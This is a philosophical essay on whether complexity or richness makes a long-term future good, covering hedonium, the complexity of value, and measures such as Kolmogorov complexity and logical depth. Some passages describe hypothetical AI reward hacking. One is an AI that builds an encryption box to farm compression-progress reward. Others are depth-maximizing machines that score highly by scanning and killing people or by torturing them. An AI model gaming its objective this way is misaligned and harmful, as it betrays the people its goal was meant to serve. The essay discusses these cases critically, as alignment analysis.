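# Confusing complexity with value in arguments about good futures

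## Simple futures, rich futures and the inference in question

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what is good or bad, and what makes one state of affairs better than another. Most of its examples are small, such as a pleasant afternoon, a broken promise or a painting that nobody looks at. Some philosophers and futurists ask the same questions about the whole long-term future, meaning everything that people and their successors might do over millions of years, perhaps across many star systems. Some of them treat complexity, diversity or richness as a mark of a good future, and simplicity or sameness as a mark of a bad one.

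The question matters in practice because a civilization can survive and still turn out badly. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, separates "Surviving" (avoiding catastrophe) from "Flourishing" (improving the future if catastrophe is avoided). Suppose the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but the future we should expect if we survive falls far short of how good it could be. Most of the room for improvement is then in the quality of that future, although the series says quality is probably harder to influence. Anyone trying to improve it needs a criterion for which futures are better, and complexity is one candidate.

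### Two pictures of the future

The simple future in these arguments is usually a universe full of hedonium, which is matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Older texts call it "orgasmium".

In a 2014 passage that Pablo Stafforini reproduces on his page *Hedonium*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how such a universe might come about. He imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It turns matter into computers and runs euphoric digital minds on them. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require and takes any computational shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows. The resulting minds might be little more than reward circuitry, copied as often as the available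 matter permits. LessWrong Wiki, the reference section of an online forum about reasoning and AI, likewise describes hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in constant bliss.

Such a universe would be an optimized future, one in which nearly all resources serve a single precisely specified goal. It would also be a monoculture, a world made up of copies of one life or experience, or very few. But hedonium is only predicted to be simple, and its definition doesn't require it. If the most efficient pleasure turned out to need elaborate minds with memories and friends, hedonium would be elaborate too.

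The opposite picture is a civilization of varied lives, projects and relationships. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described one in detail in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world worth living in. Its inhabitants do hard, interesting work instead of drudgery. They have experiences that are new to them and learn from them, and their lives improve over time and form a coherent story. They plan their own futures, and they care about friends, family and common projects. Some pain may remain, such as a blister from touching a hot stove, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds.

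The list condenses a longer series of essays on what Yudkowsky called fun theory. Some people reject utopias, or very long lives, because they expect endless boredom. To answer them, Yudkowsky asked how much fun there is in the universe and whether anyone would ever run out of it. According to LessWrong Wiki's guide to the series, the details should also show readers how many properties contribute to a life worth living, and how worthless a galaxy would probably look if something with randomly chosen goals had arranged it.

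The essay *hedonium is ai alignment* defends hedonium by comparing a fairly happy middle-class American life, full of different experiences, with an equally long life that contains only the greatest possible bliss at every instant. It argues that the second life is better because an ordinary life has many of the markers of fulfilment, while bliss is fulfilment itself, nearly by definition. This argument settles the matter only for readers who already accept that definition. A more moderate position appears in *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, which holds that some hedonium would be worth having but rejects filling the universe with it and so eliminating every other source of value.

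The varied civilization is more complex than Bostrom's stripped-down minds, but it also has friendship, knowledge, achievement and choice, which they would lack. A reader may prefer the civilization for any of these reasons, so the preference alone is weak evidence that complexity is what matters.

### The complexity of value thesis

Critics of hedonium usually begin by pointing out how many different things people value. The philosopher William Frankena compiled a well-known list of them in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as among the most comprehensive. Frankena included life and consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness, truth and understanding, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, and a just distribution of goods and evils. He also included achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and novelty, and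 a good reputation. The list covers the answers of almost every philosopher who has written on the subject, but the encyclopedia notes that it conspicuously omits the view that wildernesses or animal species have value of their own.

Complexity and diversity are not on the list either. The nearest entries are adventure and novelty, and harmony and proportion in the things people contemplate. Other entries, such as peace and contentment, would fit well in a very uneventful world.

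LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, which Yudkowsky and others edited, uses Frankena's list to illustrate the complexity of value thesis, the claim that no short rule captures what humans value. More precisely, the claim is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. The wiki presents the thesis as a problem for people who build AI, because anyone who wanted a machine to do the right thing without further human guidance would have to write a great deal of information into its goals. One page of code would not hold Frankena's list. The thesis concerns the description of value and leaves open how complex the valued things are.

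The wiki illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary exchange between an AI and a programmer who wants it to understand worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not imply.

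A natural reply is that most items on Frankena's list are only means to one of them, probably happiness. People who gain a little freedom tend to become happier. The wiki's response is to imagine a hugely powerful agent that cares only about happiness. Such an agent would have no reason to promote freedom, since it could make a vast number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. If something would be missing from that outcome, people do not want freedom merely as a means to happiness. The argument depends on that condition, and hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, can reply that nothing is missing. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick gave the most thorough statements of hedonism.

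The wiki also offers a counting argument. Suppose that a full statement of human values takes up 1,000 bytes. Very few strings of that length have a shorter description, because there are too few shorter strings. Fewer than one in a trillion trillion can be described in a string at least ten bytes shorter. (The wiki's figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is correct but much weaker than it could be.) A simple principle behind all human values would then be an extraordinary coincidence. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and a hedonist denies that human values are like that. A few laws of physics summarize an enormous number of observations, and someone who expects a few principles to summarize ethics in the same way will not find the argument persuasive. The wiki concedes that there is no central demonstration that every attempt at reduction must fail.

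The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar objection to hedonism long before anyone discussed hedonium. In 1912 he pointed out that a hedonist must prefer a world with nothing but pleasure in it to a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Moore found this absurd. He objected to the absence of those particular goods, and did not need to add that the pleasure-only world is simple.

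The complexity of value thesis is plausible but disputed. It is weaker than Yudkowsky's further claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future missing even one component of human values could lose nearly all its worth.

### Good for someone, and good in itself

Both pictures contain subjects, which are beings that have experiences, so that things can go well or badly for them. Welfare is how well or badly a life or an experience goes for the subject who has it. Valence, a narrower concept, is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Philosophers disagree about what pleasantness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism lists among the open questions whether pleasure must have a distinctive feel and whether it must be directed at something, as enjoyment of a view is directed at the view. Hedonists about welfare think that valence determines how well a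 life goes. Other philosophers think that friendship or knowledge can make a life go better for someone without making it more pleasant.

Whether something is good for a subject is a separate question from whether it is good overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but one might think it makes the world no better, or even worse. This distinction separates two objections to hedonium. A critic may say that its subjects have low welfare, because there is more to a good life than pleasure. Or the critic may grant that they all have excellent welfare and still hold that a world of such lives is a poor one. The second objection is harder to defend, because it requires something to be good or bad about a world without being good or bad for anyone in it.

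Intrinsic value is the value something has for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Medicine is valuable because it restores health, and health may be valuable only because healthy people are happier. The chain ends at whatever is good in itself. Moore looked for that end point by imagining a thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good.

Conditional value is value that something has only when a further condition holds. It differs from usefulness, though the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard showed that something can be worth having for its own sake even if its value depends on a condition. For example, people may prize a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, and not just for the meals it helps produce, but only if it is useful. Complexity might have unconditional intrinsic value, it might be good only under some condition,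 such as that the complex things are themselves good, or it might have no value of its own.

### The inference in numbered premises

With these terms in place, the reasoning that links complexity to value is easy to write down. One version condemns simple futures:

1. What we value is complex.
2. This future is simple.
3. Therefore this future is bad.

The other recommends complex ones:

1. What we value is complex.
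2. This future is complex.
3. Therefore this future is good.

Neither conclusion follows, because in both arguments premise 1 describes how long a statement of our values would have to be, while premise 2 describes what a future contains. A plain concrete shed can meet a thousand-page building code that an ornate palace violates. Similarly, a simple future might meet a long and intricate standard of value, and a complex one might fail it, depending on the standard's content.

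A LessWrong user named Dmytry reasoned this way in *complexity based moral values*, suggesting that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity. He wrote that happiness seems worth pursuing when it comes from rich stimuli and passes through elaborate neural circuitry, but seems bad when it comes from a wire, a resistor and a battery. The wire revolted him because it was simple. One commenter replied that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. They are glad if a friend enjoys a painting, but would not be glad in the same way if the friend were happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars on the road that morning was prime. Dmytry objected that this arithmetic is far simpler than the image recognition that a painting demands. Another commenter answered that the cars stood in for any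 arbitrary and complicated reason, since English has short names only for the complicated things that people already care about. This answer succeeds because a reason for happiness can be as complicated as one likes and still be one that nobody has any cause to welcome.

One of Yudkowsky's own remarks could lead readers to make the inference. In *31 Laws of Fun* he warns that if people needed each other less, human existence would become less complex, and he calls this "a step in the wrong direction". But the same passage also mentions people's sympathy for one another, which is a different kind of reason. A participant in a 2016 online discussion, *Rationality Reading Group*, attributes to him the principle that complexity should never be a goal in itself. Yudkowsky had stated it as advice on solving problems, so it does not settle what he thinks about good futures, but it hardly fits the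 idea that complexity alone makes a future good.

The argument against simple futures can also be circular. LessWrong Wiki notes that people who dislike hedonium use its undesirability to show that human values do not all reduce to happiness. Someone who then cites the complexity of value to prove that hedonium is bad is assuming the conclusion. The word "bad" is also ambiguous. An older version of LessWrong Wiki's entry on complex values warns of a future that is merely "a dull, boring loss", which would be a wasted opportunity. That is much less serious than a future worse than an empty universe.

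Adding a premise can repair the reasoning, and some writers add one openly. In *Universal Ethics* (2019), Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye propose that organized complexity has intrinsic value. For them, value depends on the long computation needed to produce things such as living beings, books and scientific theories, not simply on the number of bits of information. With a premise like this, the argument is valid, and the remaining dispute is whether the premise is true.

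Anyone judging such an argument should take the steps in this order:

1. Say what is complex (the values, the physical world, the minds in it or their experiences) and by what measure.
2. Imagine a future that is complex by that measure and contains no subjects, and ask whether the argument still implies that it is good.
3. Ask the same about an equally complex future full of suffering.
4. Write out the missing premise, in a form that gives acceptable answers in both test cases, and look for reasons to believe it.
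5. Decide whether variety, meaning how different the lives or experiences in a world are from one another, matters in itself when all the lives are good, or only for what it leads to.
6. If variety does matter in itself, choose a rule for how much it counts, and make sure that the rule never ranks a world higher because someone in it suffers instead of living well.
7. Apply the rule to several futures with actual numbers, and check whether the resulting order is one that a person could accept.

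## Saying what is complex, and by what measure

People who call a future complex may be describing the values by which they judge it, the outcome itself, or the process that leads there. These can easily differ in complexity. For example, the goal of turning all available matter into gold can be stated in one sentence, and a universe of gold would be monotonous, but getting there would require nuclear physics and interstellar travel.

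### Values and outcomes

In a 2010 LessWrong post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the cryptographer Wei Dai accepted the complexity of value thesis but noticed that others who accepted it tended to assume that an agent with complex values must create a complex future. His counterexample was an alien with all the values of a typical human being plus a wish to fill the universe with hedonium. The alien cares about this wish vastly more than any of his other goals. While he can't fulfill it, he behaves much like anyone else. But if he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, the AI will build the hedonium, and the universe will end up simple even though his values are no less complex than ours.

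Values and outcomes can pair up in four ways:

- Simple values, simple outcome: an agent that wants only gold, and has the means to get it, leaves a universe of gold.
- Simple values, complex outcome: Tim Tyler, who commented on the post, gave the example of trying to have as many offspring as possible. That goal is very short, and a world of creatures that behave as if they had it contains orchids, beetles and whales.
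- Complex values, simple outcome: Dai's alien gets his hedonium.
- Complex values, complex outcome: people who want many unrelated things build the kind of varied civilization that Yudkowsky described.

Dai suspected that humans might partly share the alien's situation. Most human desires seem to need far less than a galaxy's resources, since a person has use for only so many friends or paintings. If a few desires keep growing with the resources available, they will shape most of a very large future. Suppose that friendship, art and everything else of that kind are together worth at most 10 units, while pleasure yields one unit per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, nearly all the value then comes from pleasure. This result depends on adding the values together. If total value is instead pleasure multiplied by friendship, a future without friendship is worth nothing, and Dai accepted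 that anyone designing a future would then have to keep both. He did not know which case describes human beings.

### A limit on how complex the best outcome can be

The commenters went on to argue about whether simple values put any limit on outcomes. They do, if "complex" means high Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Let S be a finite set of possible outcomes, and let U be a computable utility function, meaning a rule that a computer can follow to give every outcome a score. Then at least one of the top-scoring outcomes, call it x*, satisfies

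K(x*) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on U or S. To see why, build a program from three parts:

1. The shortest program that lists the outcomes in S.
2. The shortest program that computes U.
3. A fixed loop that scores each outcome in turn, remembers the first one with the highest score, and prints it at the end.

This program prints x*, so the shortest program for x* is no longer than this one. The bound needs a small extra term unless each part marks where it ends. If U takes 8,000 bits, S takes 2,000 and the loop takes 500, some best outcome can be described in at most 10,500 bits, even if a verbatim record of it would fill every hard drive on Earth.

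Kolmogorov complexity may be a poor reason to prefer a varied civilization to hedonium. If human values fit into 1,000 bytes, as assumed in the counting argument for the complexity of value thesis, and the set of options has a short description, then some best possible civilization has a short description too. It would still look far more complicated than hedonium, just as the Mandelbrot set looks endlessly intricate even though a few lines of code can draw it.

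The bound sets an upper limit on the complexity of the best outcome. More complex values raise that limit, but the best outcome can still be simple, which is why the alien's long list of values can end in hedonium. We therefore can't infer from a simple future that whoever made it had simple values. We also can't infer complex values from a complex future, because the extra bits may have come from S, or the agent may have fallen well short of the best outcome.

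Tyler objected that the phrase "a galaxy-conquering civilization" may be short, but any real one would take a great many bits to describe, because its builders would have had to work around particular stars, distances and rivals. In terms of the bound, this makes K(S) large, because outcomes that someone can actually reach from here include details of the Milky Way. Tyler also pointed out that a simple problem can have complex solutions. For example, one correct answer to "Find a root of sin(x)" is pi multiplied by a random whole number with a million digits.

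His opponent first claimed that no simple problem has a complex solution, then narrowed this to the claim that no simple problem has only complex solutions. For example, zero is also a root of sin(x). Tyler conceded that one of his early examples, a five-cell pattern in Conway's Game of Life that grows into a sprawling mess, is not complex in Kolmogorov's sense, though it is in others. They also agreed that a short description may not help much in building the thing it describes. The loop in the proof, for instance, would have to score every possible future one by one, which nobody could do.

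The narrower claim still requires U to be computable. For example, a utility function that scores each 1,000-bit string by its Kolmogorov complexity takes one line to state, but the strings it scores highest have no description shorter than about 1,000 bits. The bound does not apply because no computer can evaluate the function. Someone who values complexity itself may therefore have simple values that only a complex outcome can satisfy.

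### Four measures

Everything so far has used Kolmogorov complexity, defined as K(x) = min{|p| : M(p) = x}, where M is a general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. Using a different computer changes the result by at most a constant, because one machine can run another's programs once it has a translator. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) note in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, and this makes the measure unstable for short strings. No program can compute K(x) for every x, and compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity.

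Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser needs to identify the message a source has sent. The formula is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible messages x. In Quanta Magazine's example, identifying a letter picked at random from the English alphabet takes about 4.7 questions. A week's weather takes fewer questions in San Diego than in St. Louis, because one question ("Are all seven days sunny?") has a decent chance of settling it in San Diego. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that Kolmogorov complexity is a property of an individual object, whereas entropy is a property of a source with known characteristics. A single string or a single world therefore has no entropy unless someone specifies what else its source might have produced.

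Both measures are high for noise. The physicist Charles Bennett wanted one that is high for living things, and proposed logical depth, the amount of computation it takes to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. Bennett (2012) explains the idea in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* The shortest program for an object is the simplest explanation of it, so that program's running time indicates how long the object's history plausibly was.

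Bennett's definition of depth went through several versions, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes. The simplest uses the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. This is fragile, because a program one bit longer might run a million times faster. The next version therefore uses the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is at most s bits longer than the shortest. In Bennett's 2012 version, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. In other words, any faster account of the object's origin has to assume at least s bits without explanation.

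Bennett proved a "slow growth law" for depth: a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. He illustrated it with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding one bacterium greatly increases the depth of the flask's contents, because the bacterium contains evidence of billions of years of evolution. The depth barely changes as the bacterium multiplies to fill the flask. A trillion copies of a life therefore have about the same depth as one, so depth is a poor guide to how much life a world contains. It is also a poor guide to how much those lives differ from one another, which needs separate measures.

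The fourth measure, compression progress, depends on the observer. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) imagines someone who stores everything they perceive and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Data are beautiful to that observer if, given what they already know, the data take few bits to encode. Data are interesting while the number of bits is falling, and the reward is the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity saved many bits because one short formula covers a huge number of observations of falling objects.

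### A constant string, a random string and the digits of pi

The differences are easiest to see with three strings of 1,000 bits each: all zeros, the record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and the first 1,000 binary digits of pi.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Shannon entropy | Logical depth | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very low | 0 bits, if the source always sends zeros | Very low | A little, once |
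| Coin tosses | Almost certainly close to 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Very low | None |
| Digits of pi | Low | 0 bits, if the source always sends pi | Higher | A lot, once, for an observer who discovers the rule |

The coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, by the same counting argument as before. But they are shallow, because a program can contain the whole string and print it. Schmidhuber similarly argues that an observer who sits in the dark and one who watches white noise on a screen both get bored, because neither has anything left to learn.

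An observer who only counted ones and zeros would take pi's binary digits for coin tosses and estimate their entropy at about 1,000 bits. At this length, the digits are less compressible than the table suggests, because a program of 100 characters, at eight bits each, takes 800 bits and saves only 200. The saving is much larger for longer strings, since the same program can print a million digits with about ten more bits to state the larger number.

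Pi is not especially deep. *Universal Ethics* gives its first million digits as an example of large logical depth, but a laptop can produce them within seconds. *Relativized depth* (2021) uses a stricter definition for infinite sequences. It calls a sequence deep if imposing any computable time limit on the programs makes the shortest description longer, by an amount that grows without bound as more of the sequence is described. Every computable sequence, including pi, fails this test, and so does every random one. Pi is deeper than a row of zeros, but a genome or a library would be a better example of what Bennett had in mind.

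Soler-Toscano and colleagues tested whether the two algorithmic measures differ in practice. They took all two-symbol Turing machines (idealized computers) with five internal states and used symmetries to avoid running most of them, which left about 9.7 trillion to run. For each short string the machines produced, they estimated Kolmogorov complexity from how often it appeared, and depth from running times. They found no correlation beyond what the theory predicts. We can't infer much about worlds from such tiny strings, but the result confirms that a high score on one measure is no evidence of a high score on the other.

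Someone who ranks worlds by Kolmogorov complexity or entropy must therefore prefer static to a symphony recording of the same size. A ranking by depth favours whatever took a long computation to produce, and a ranking by compression progress favours whatever an observer is currently learning to predict. None of the four measures depends on whether experiences are good or bad for those who have them. Some people have still tried to base values on such a measure.

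### Compression progress as the goal

Schmidhuber presents compression progress as a theory of curiosity and as a useful drive to build into machines that also have other goals. He deliberately leaves out ordinary pleasure. He writes that someone may call a hot bath on a cold day "beautiful", but that this is not the kind of beauty he means.

He went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, he argued that no goal for an AI would be better or more ethical than compressing what it perceives ever more tightly. He expected this goal to motivate science and art.

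Yudkowsky replied from the audience that something else would score much higher. He recounts this in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford. The AI could build a box that picks a secret key, uses it to encrypt a long run of ones, and sends out the result. Without the key, the stream looks random, so the AI has to store it bit by bit. Once the box reveals the key, the AI can compress the whole stream to a run of ones plus the key and the encryption method. With a million ones and a 256-bit key, this saves nearly a million bits. The AI can then repeat the process with a new key, making these gains faster than any scientist makes discoveries.

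The stream had a short description all along, and only the AI's ability to find it changed. The box therefore creates a great deal of compression progress without making anything in the world more complex or more worth understanding. Arbital draws the general lesson that people who propose a goal usually check it against the options that occur to them, which tend to be ones they like, such as art and science, while a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set.

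Looks (2010), crediting Rayhawk, made the related criticism in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* that not everything interesting by Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to humans. He added that people also like rewards whose form keeps them from being sated too soon, and often prefer these rewards to compression progress.

These objections are decisive against compression progress as the only goal, but they are much weaker against the modest view that learning is one good thing among others. Something can be worth having even if pursuing it to the exclusion of everything else would be a disaster.

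### Logical depth as the goal

Bennett himself has considered depth as a standard of value. In his slides *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) asked whether mathematics could supply a less human-centred definition of good. He suggested that a good deed is one that increases the complexity of the universe by building something that would be hard to replace. This explains why it is so bad to destroy the last copy of a good book or the last members of a species.

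One problem Bennett saw is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. His possible answer was to average over the weapon's consequences, since Hiroshima lost a great many private thoughts, relationships and artefacts within seconds. Another problem is how depth treats copies. A thousand copies of a book are scarcely more valuable than one, but nobody wants to say the same about the happiness of a thousand people. Bennett replied that people's experiences scarcely overlap. That may be true of people today, but it makes the value of a second happy person depend on how people differ. Bennett concluded that an ethics based on mathematics is possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

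The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already raised a more basic objection in *Measuring Complexity* (1994). He agreed that depth comes closer to value than a count of bits does. A hot gas takes as much information to describe as the DNA of a California condor, but only the condor took millions of years of evolution. Still, he argued that depth measures cost. The last condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, but the cow is more use to someone who needs a meal or a jacket. Calling a thing valuable because it was expensive to make repeats the mistake Szabo saw in Marx's labour theory of value. And if two tools do the same job, the simpler one is usually better.

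A LessWrong post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, tried to tie depth to humanity. Its author wanted a goal for an extremely powerful machine that would keep human history going without anyone having to spell out human values. After several false starts, a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, settled on this formula:

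g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Here u is a description of the future universe, and h is a description of present humanity, including DNA, brains, culture and perhaps the whole historical record. D(u) is the depth of the future, and D(u/h) is the computation still needed to produce u when h is already given. The difference, D(u) − D(u/h), is the computation saved by starting from h.

Suppose h has a depth of 80 units, and compare two futures with a depth of 100 each. In one, human life has continued for a few thousand years, so computing it from h takes only 20 more units, and g is 100 − 20 = 80. In the other, machines have wiped out every trace of humanity and covered the Earth with crystals that make more machines. Knowing h doesn't help compute that future, so g is 100 − 100 = 0, and the formula correctly ranks it below the first.

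The measure does less well with other futures. One commenter concluded that the machine would run h through a very long scrambling procedure and tile the universe with the result. The post's author was not convinced, and pointed out that tiling would limit the universe's depth. But a scrambled record with a depth of 100 that takes 20 units to compute from h also scores 80, the same as the human civilization. A universe that contains only a stored, unscrambled copy of h has a depth of 80 and takes almost no work to compute from h, so it scores 80 too. That is the highest possible score if knowing h can save at most the work that went into h, which the author had assumed as a rough rule in the earlier discussion. Another commenter had worried about a similar case, in which a machine scans everyone's brain, puts the data in a secure vault and kills the living.

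Readers of the two posts raised further objections:

- Depth may not track even ordinary improvements. One commenter saw no reason why the first version should rank a future in which he avoids stubbing his toe above one in which he stubs it. The author answered that the aim was only to preserve human existence.
- People might produce the most depth while in pain, if pain makes them think frantically, and the machine would then have a reason to torture them.
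- If the best possible future turned out to consist of vast numbers of very happy kittens, the machine would miss it and build something more elaborate.
- The description h does nearly all the work. Anyone who could write it could simply instruct the machine to keep what it describes in existence, and would have no need of depth.

The last of these seems the most damaging, because it applies even if the formula works as intended. Any protection the proposal offers comes from its reference to humanity, and depth mostly adds new ways for the proposal to fail.

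### A measure that changes during the debate

Dmytry's post *complexity based moral values* never settles on a measure of complexity. Dmytry mentions Kolmogorov complexity but notes that it is high for random data, and prefers an intuitive notion on which neither noise nor a regular signal is complex. A commenter remarked that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy. Dmytry agreed and added that the best way to maximize entropy would be to heat a person to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole.

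Another commenter asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that tied happiness to a hash function (a procedure for scrambling data) that was far more complex than whatever governs happiness now and unrelated to it. Dmytry answered that hash functions are simple and that recognizing images is hard, so he was now treating complexity as difficulty. When asked for a definition, he suggested the size of the representation inside a person's head, and said that people file random data under "random" because they don't care about its exact contents. The commenter already suspected that this measure counted only information that Dmytry found interesting. If so, the theory is that people value whatever contains a lot of what interests them, which may well be true but no longer explains value in terms of complexity.

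Someone else in the thread compared complexity in morality with consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but a person who aims for consistency may give up a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, the things people value may turn out to be complex even though complexity is not what makes them valuable.

### Signs that the meaning has switched

A good check on any argument of this kind is to replace "complex" with its definition wherever it appears, and see whether the sentences still support one another. Several things suggest that they won't:

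- The evidence concerns values and the conclusion concerns the world. Someone cites the length of Frankena's list, for example, and then praises a future for its number of species.
- The measure gains an exception each time a counterexample comes up. Excluding noise is reasonable, and Bennett had a principled way to do it. But if the exceptions always match what the speaker dislikes, the dislikes are deciding the matter.
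- "Complex" starts to mean "difficult". A universe of gold is hard to make and easy to describe.
- The level of description changes. In the discussion of the first depth proposal, one side contrasted a happy school with a factory whose human workers act as the parts of a computer. A critic replied that the factory is simple only as a description of human activity. At the level of atoms, there is no reason to expect it to be any shallower than the school.
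- A claim about one thing becomes a claim about many. One human life may be enormously complex, but printing a trillion copies of its description takes only about 40 bits more than printing one.

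## Testing the argument on a complex future with nobody in it

A civilization could score highly on any of these measures of complexity with nobody in it. Bostrom described one in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "a Disneyland with no children". Its economy is extraordinarily productive, its technology is far ahead of ours, and some of its structures are more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today. But no being in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally, so nobody benefits from any of this.

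### How a society could lose its inhabitants

Ten years earlier, Bostrom (2004) had explained in *The Future of Human Evolution* how such a society might come about. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far produced more complexity, knowledge and consciousness.

In his scenario, people learn to run their minds as software, and these "uploads" make many copies of themselves. Engineers then work out how to isolate single mental skills and connect skills from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its personal life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they are less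 efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be only modules trading with other modules and no complete mind anywhere, even though nobody decided to give up consciousness.

Bostrom did not predict this outcome. He acknowledged that the most efficient arrangement might be bundles of skills about the size of a human mind, for instance if a mathematics module only works well with a language module built to fit it. But he saw no strong reason to expect that, since human minds may be the best design only for human neurons. He also considered whether play or consciousness might survive as a costly signal of quality, like a peacock's tail. He doubted it, because uploads may reproduce without sex and could hire auditors to verify each other's quality more cheaply.

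Multinational corporations and nation states are already very complex. Most people assume that these organizations have no experiences beyond those of the people in them, and value them only for what they do for people. If a company benefits nobody, we can close it without wronging it. Bostrom's uninhabited society resembles such a company, except that it has no staff, customers or shareholders. He did not object to the society being made of machines, and a world of conscious machines whose welfare mattered would not be uninhabited in his sense.

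### Holding the structure fixed

Bostrom's case can serve as a test for any argument that moves from complexity to value:

1. Describe the future without mentioning experiences, and score it by whichever measure of complexity the argument uses.
2. Suppose that nothing in this future has experiences, and leave everything else as it was. The score stays the same.
3. Rule out visitors, descendants and anyone else who might later enjoy or use what is there.
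4. Ask whether this future is better than an equally empty one that is simple, such as a universe of bare rock.

Someone who answers no to the last question thinks complexity has no value without subjects, so a high score alone can't show that a future is good. Someone who answers yes still has to say how much better it is, and how that amount compares with what disappeared in step 2.

Many philosophers would object to step 2. If consciousness simply is a certain kind of physical or functional organization, nobody can remove it and leave the organization in place. The philosopher Andrew Lee has a good reply in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018), which is that when we evaluate things, we need only consider what might be true for all we know. For example, we can ask how much it would matter if lobsters were conscious, and how much if they weren't, even though one of the two may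 be strictly impossible. We can ask the same about a civilization of machines.

Lee also discusses a bargain that the philosopher William Seager used to illustrate the value of consciousness. The devil offers to make you the richest and most successful person on the planet, but you will lose all consciousness, and nobody else will notice. Seager thought accepting would be tantamount to dying, which seems right. He concluded that consciousness is valuable in itself. Lee rejects this inference because the bargain shows only that some conscious experiences are worth having, and consciousness may just be necessary for them. The weaker conclusion is enough here, because if all the goods in a life require consciousness, a future without it contains none of them, however successful its economy is.

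The test is less clear-cut for people who think a being can matter morally without being conscious. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* mentions several philosophers who base moral standing on certain kinds of desire or agency. If a desire is just a state that plays a particular role in guiding behaviour, then step 2 removes none of the desires. Bostrom stipulates that his society contains nobody who matters morally, but a defender of these views might say that any society as intelligent as the one he describes would contain such beings. Even then, the value would come from beings whose desires could be satisfied or frustrated, not from complexity. The test would need a different example, such as an intricate system of storms or crystals that pursues nothing.

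A negative answer in step 4 rules out unconditional value for complexity, but complexity might still have conditional value, improving a world that has people in it even though it is worthless alone. Moore thought that many goods work this way. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony arouses. The emotion would be worth little if someone felt it without hearing any notes, and hearing the notes is not enough if the listener misses the melody and harmony. Together, the emotion and the perception of the music form a very valuable whole.

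### Whether a paperclip maximizer would be dull

Yudkowsky described a similar case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a machine with every human value except concern for subjective experience. The machine makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He said he did not know whether such a machine was possible, but he thought a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

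The essay defends his claim that value is fragile. His standard example of a future that has lost its value is one shaped by a paperclip maximizer, an AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. But he also wrote that such a future would very probably look "dull", and that word caused trouble in the comments.

When another reader agreed that the relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would probably make the universe dull, Tim Tyler asked how anyone could call such a universe dull. He argued that a paperclip maximizer would presumably master molecular nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, space travel and fusion, and learn to take planets apart and farm stars.

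Tyler has a point if "dull" means boring to look at. One reader of a related discussion predicted that people could write many very interesting books about a paperclip maximizer's life, and a physicist would surely love to see its reactors. But the physicist and the readers of those books would be subjects, so step 3 of the test removes them. That leaves a large industry that interests nobody, and Tyler's list of technologies gives no reason to think it good.

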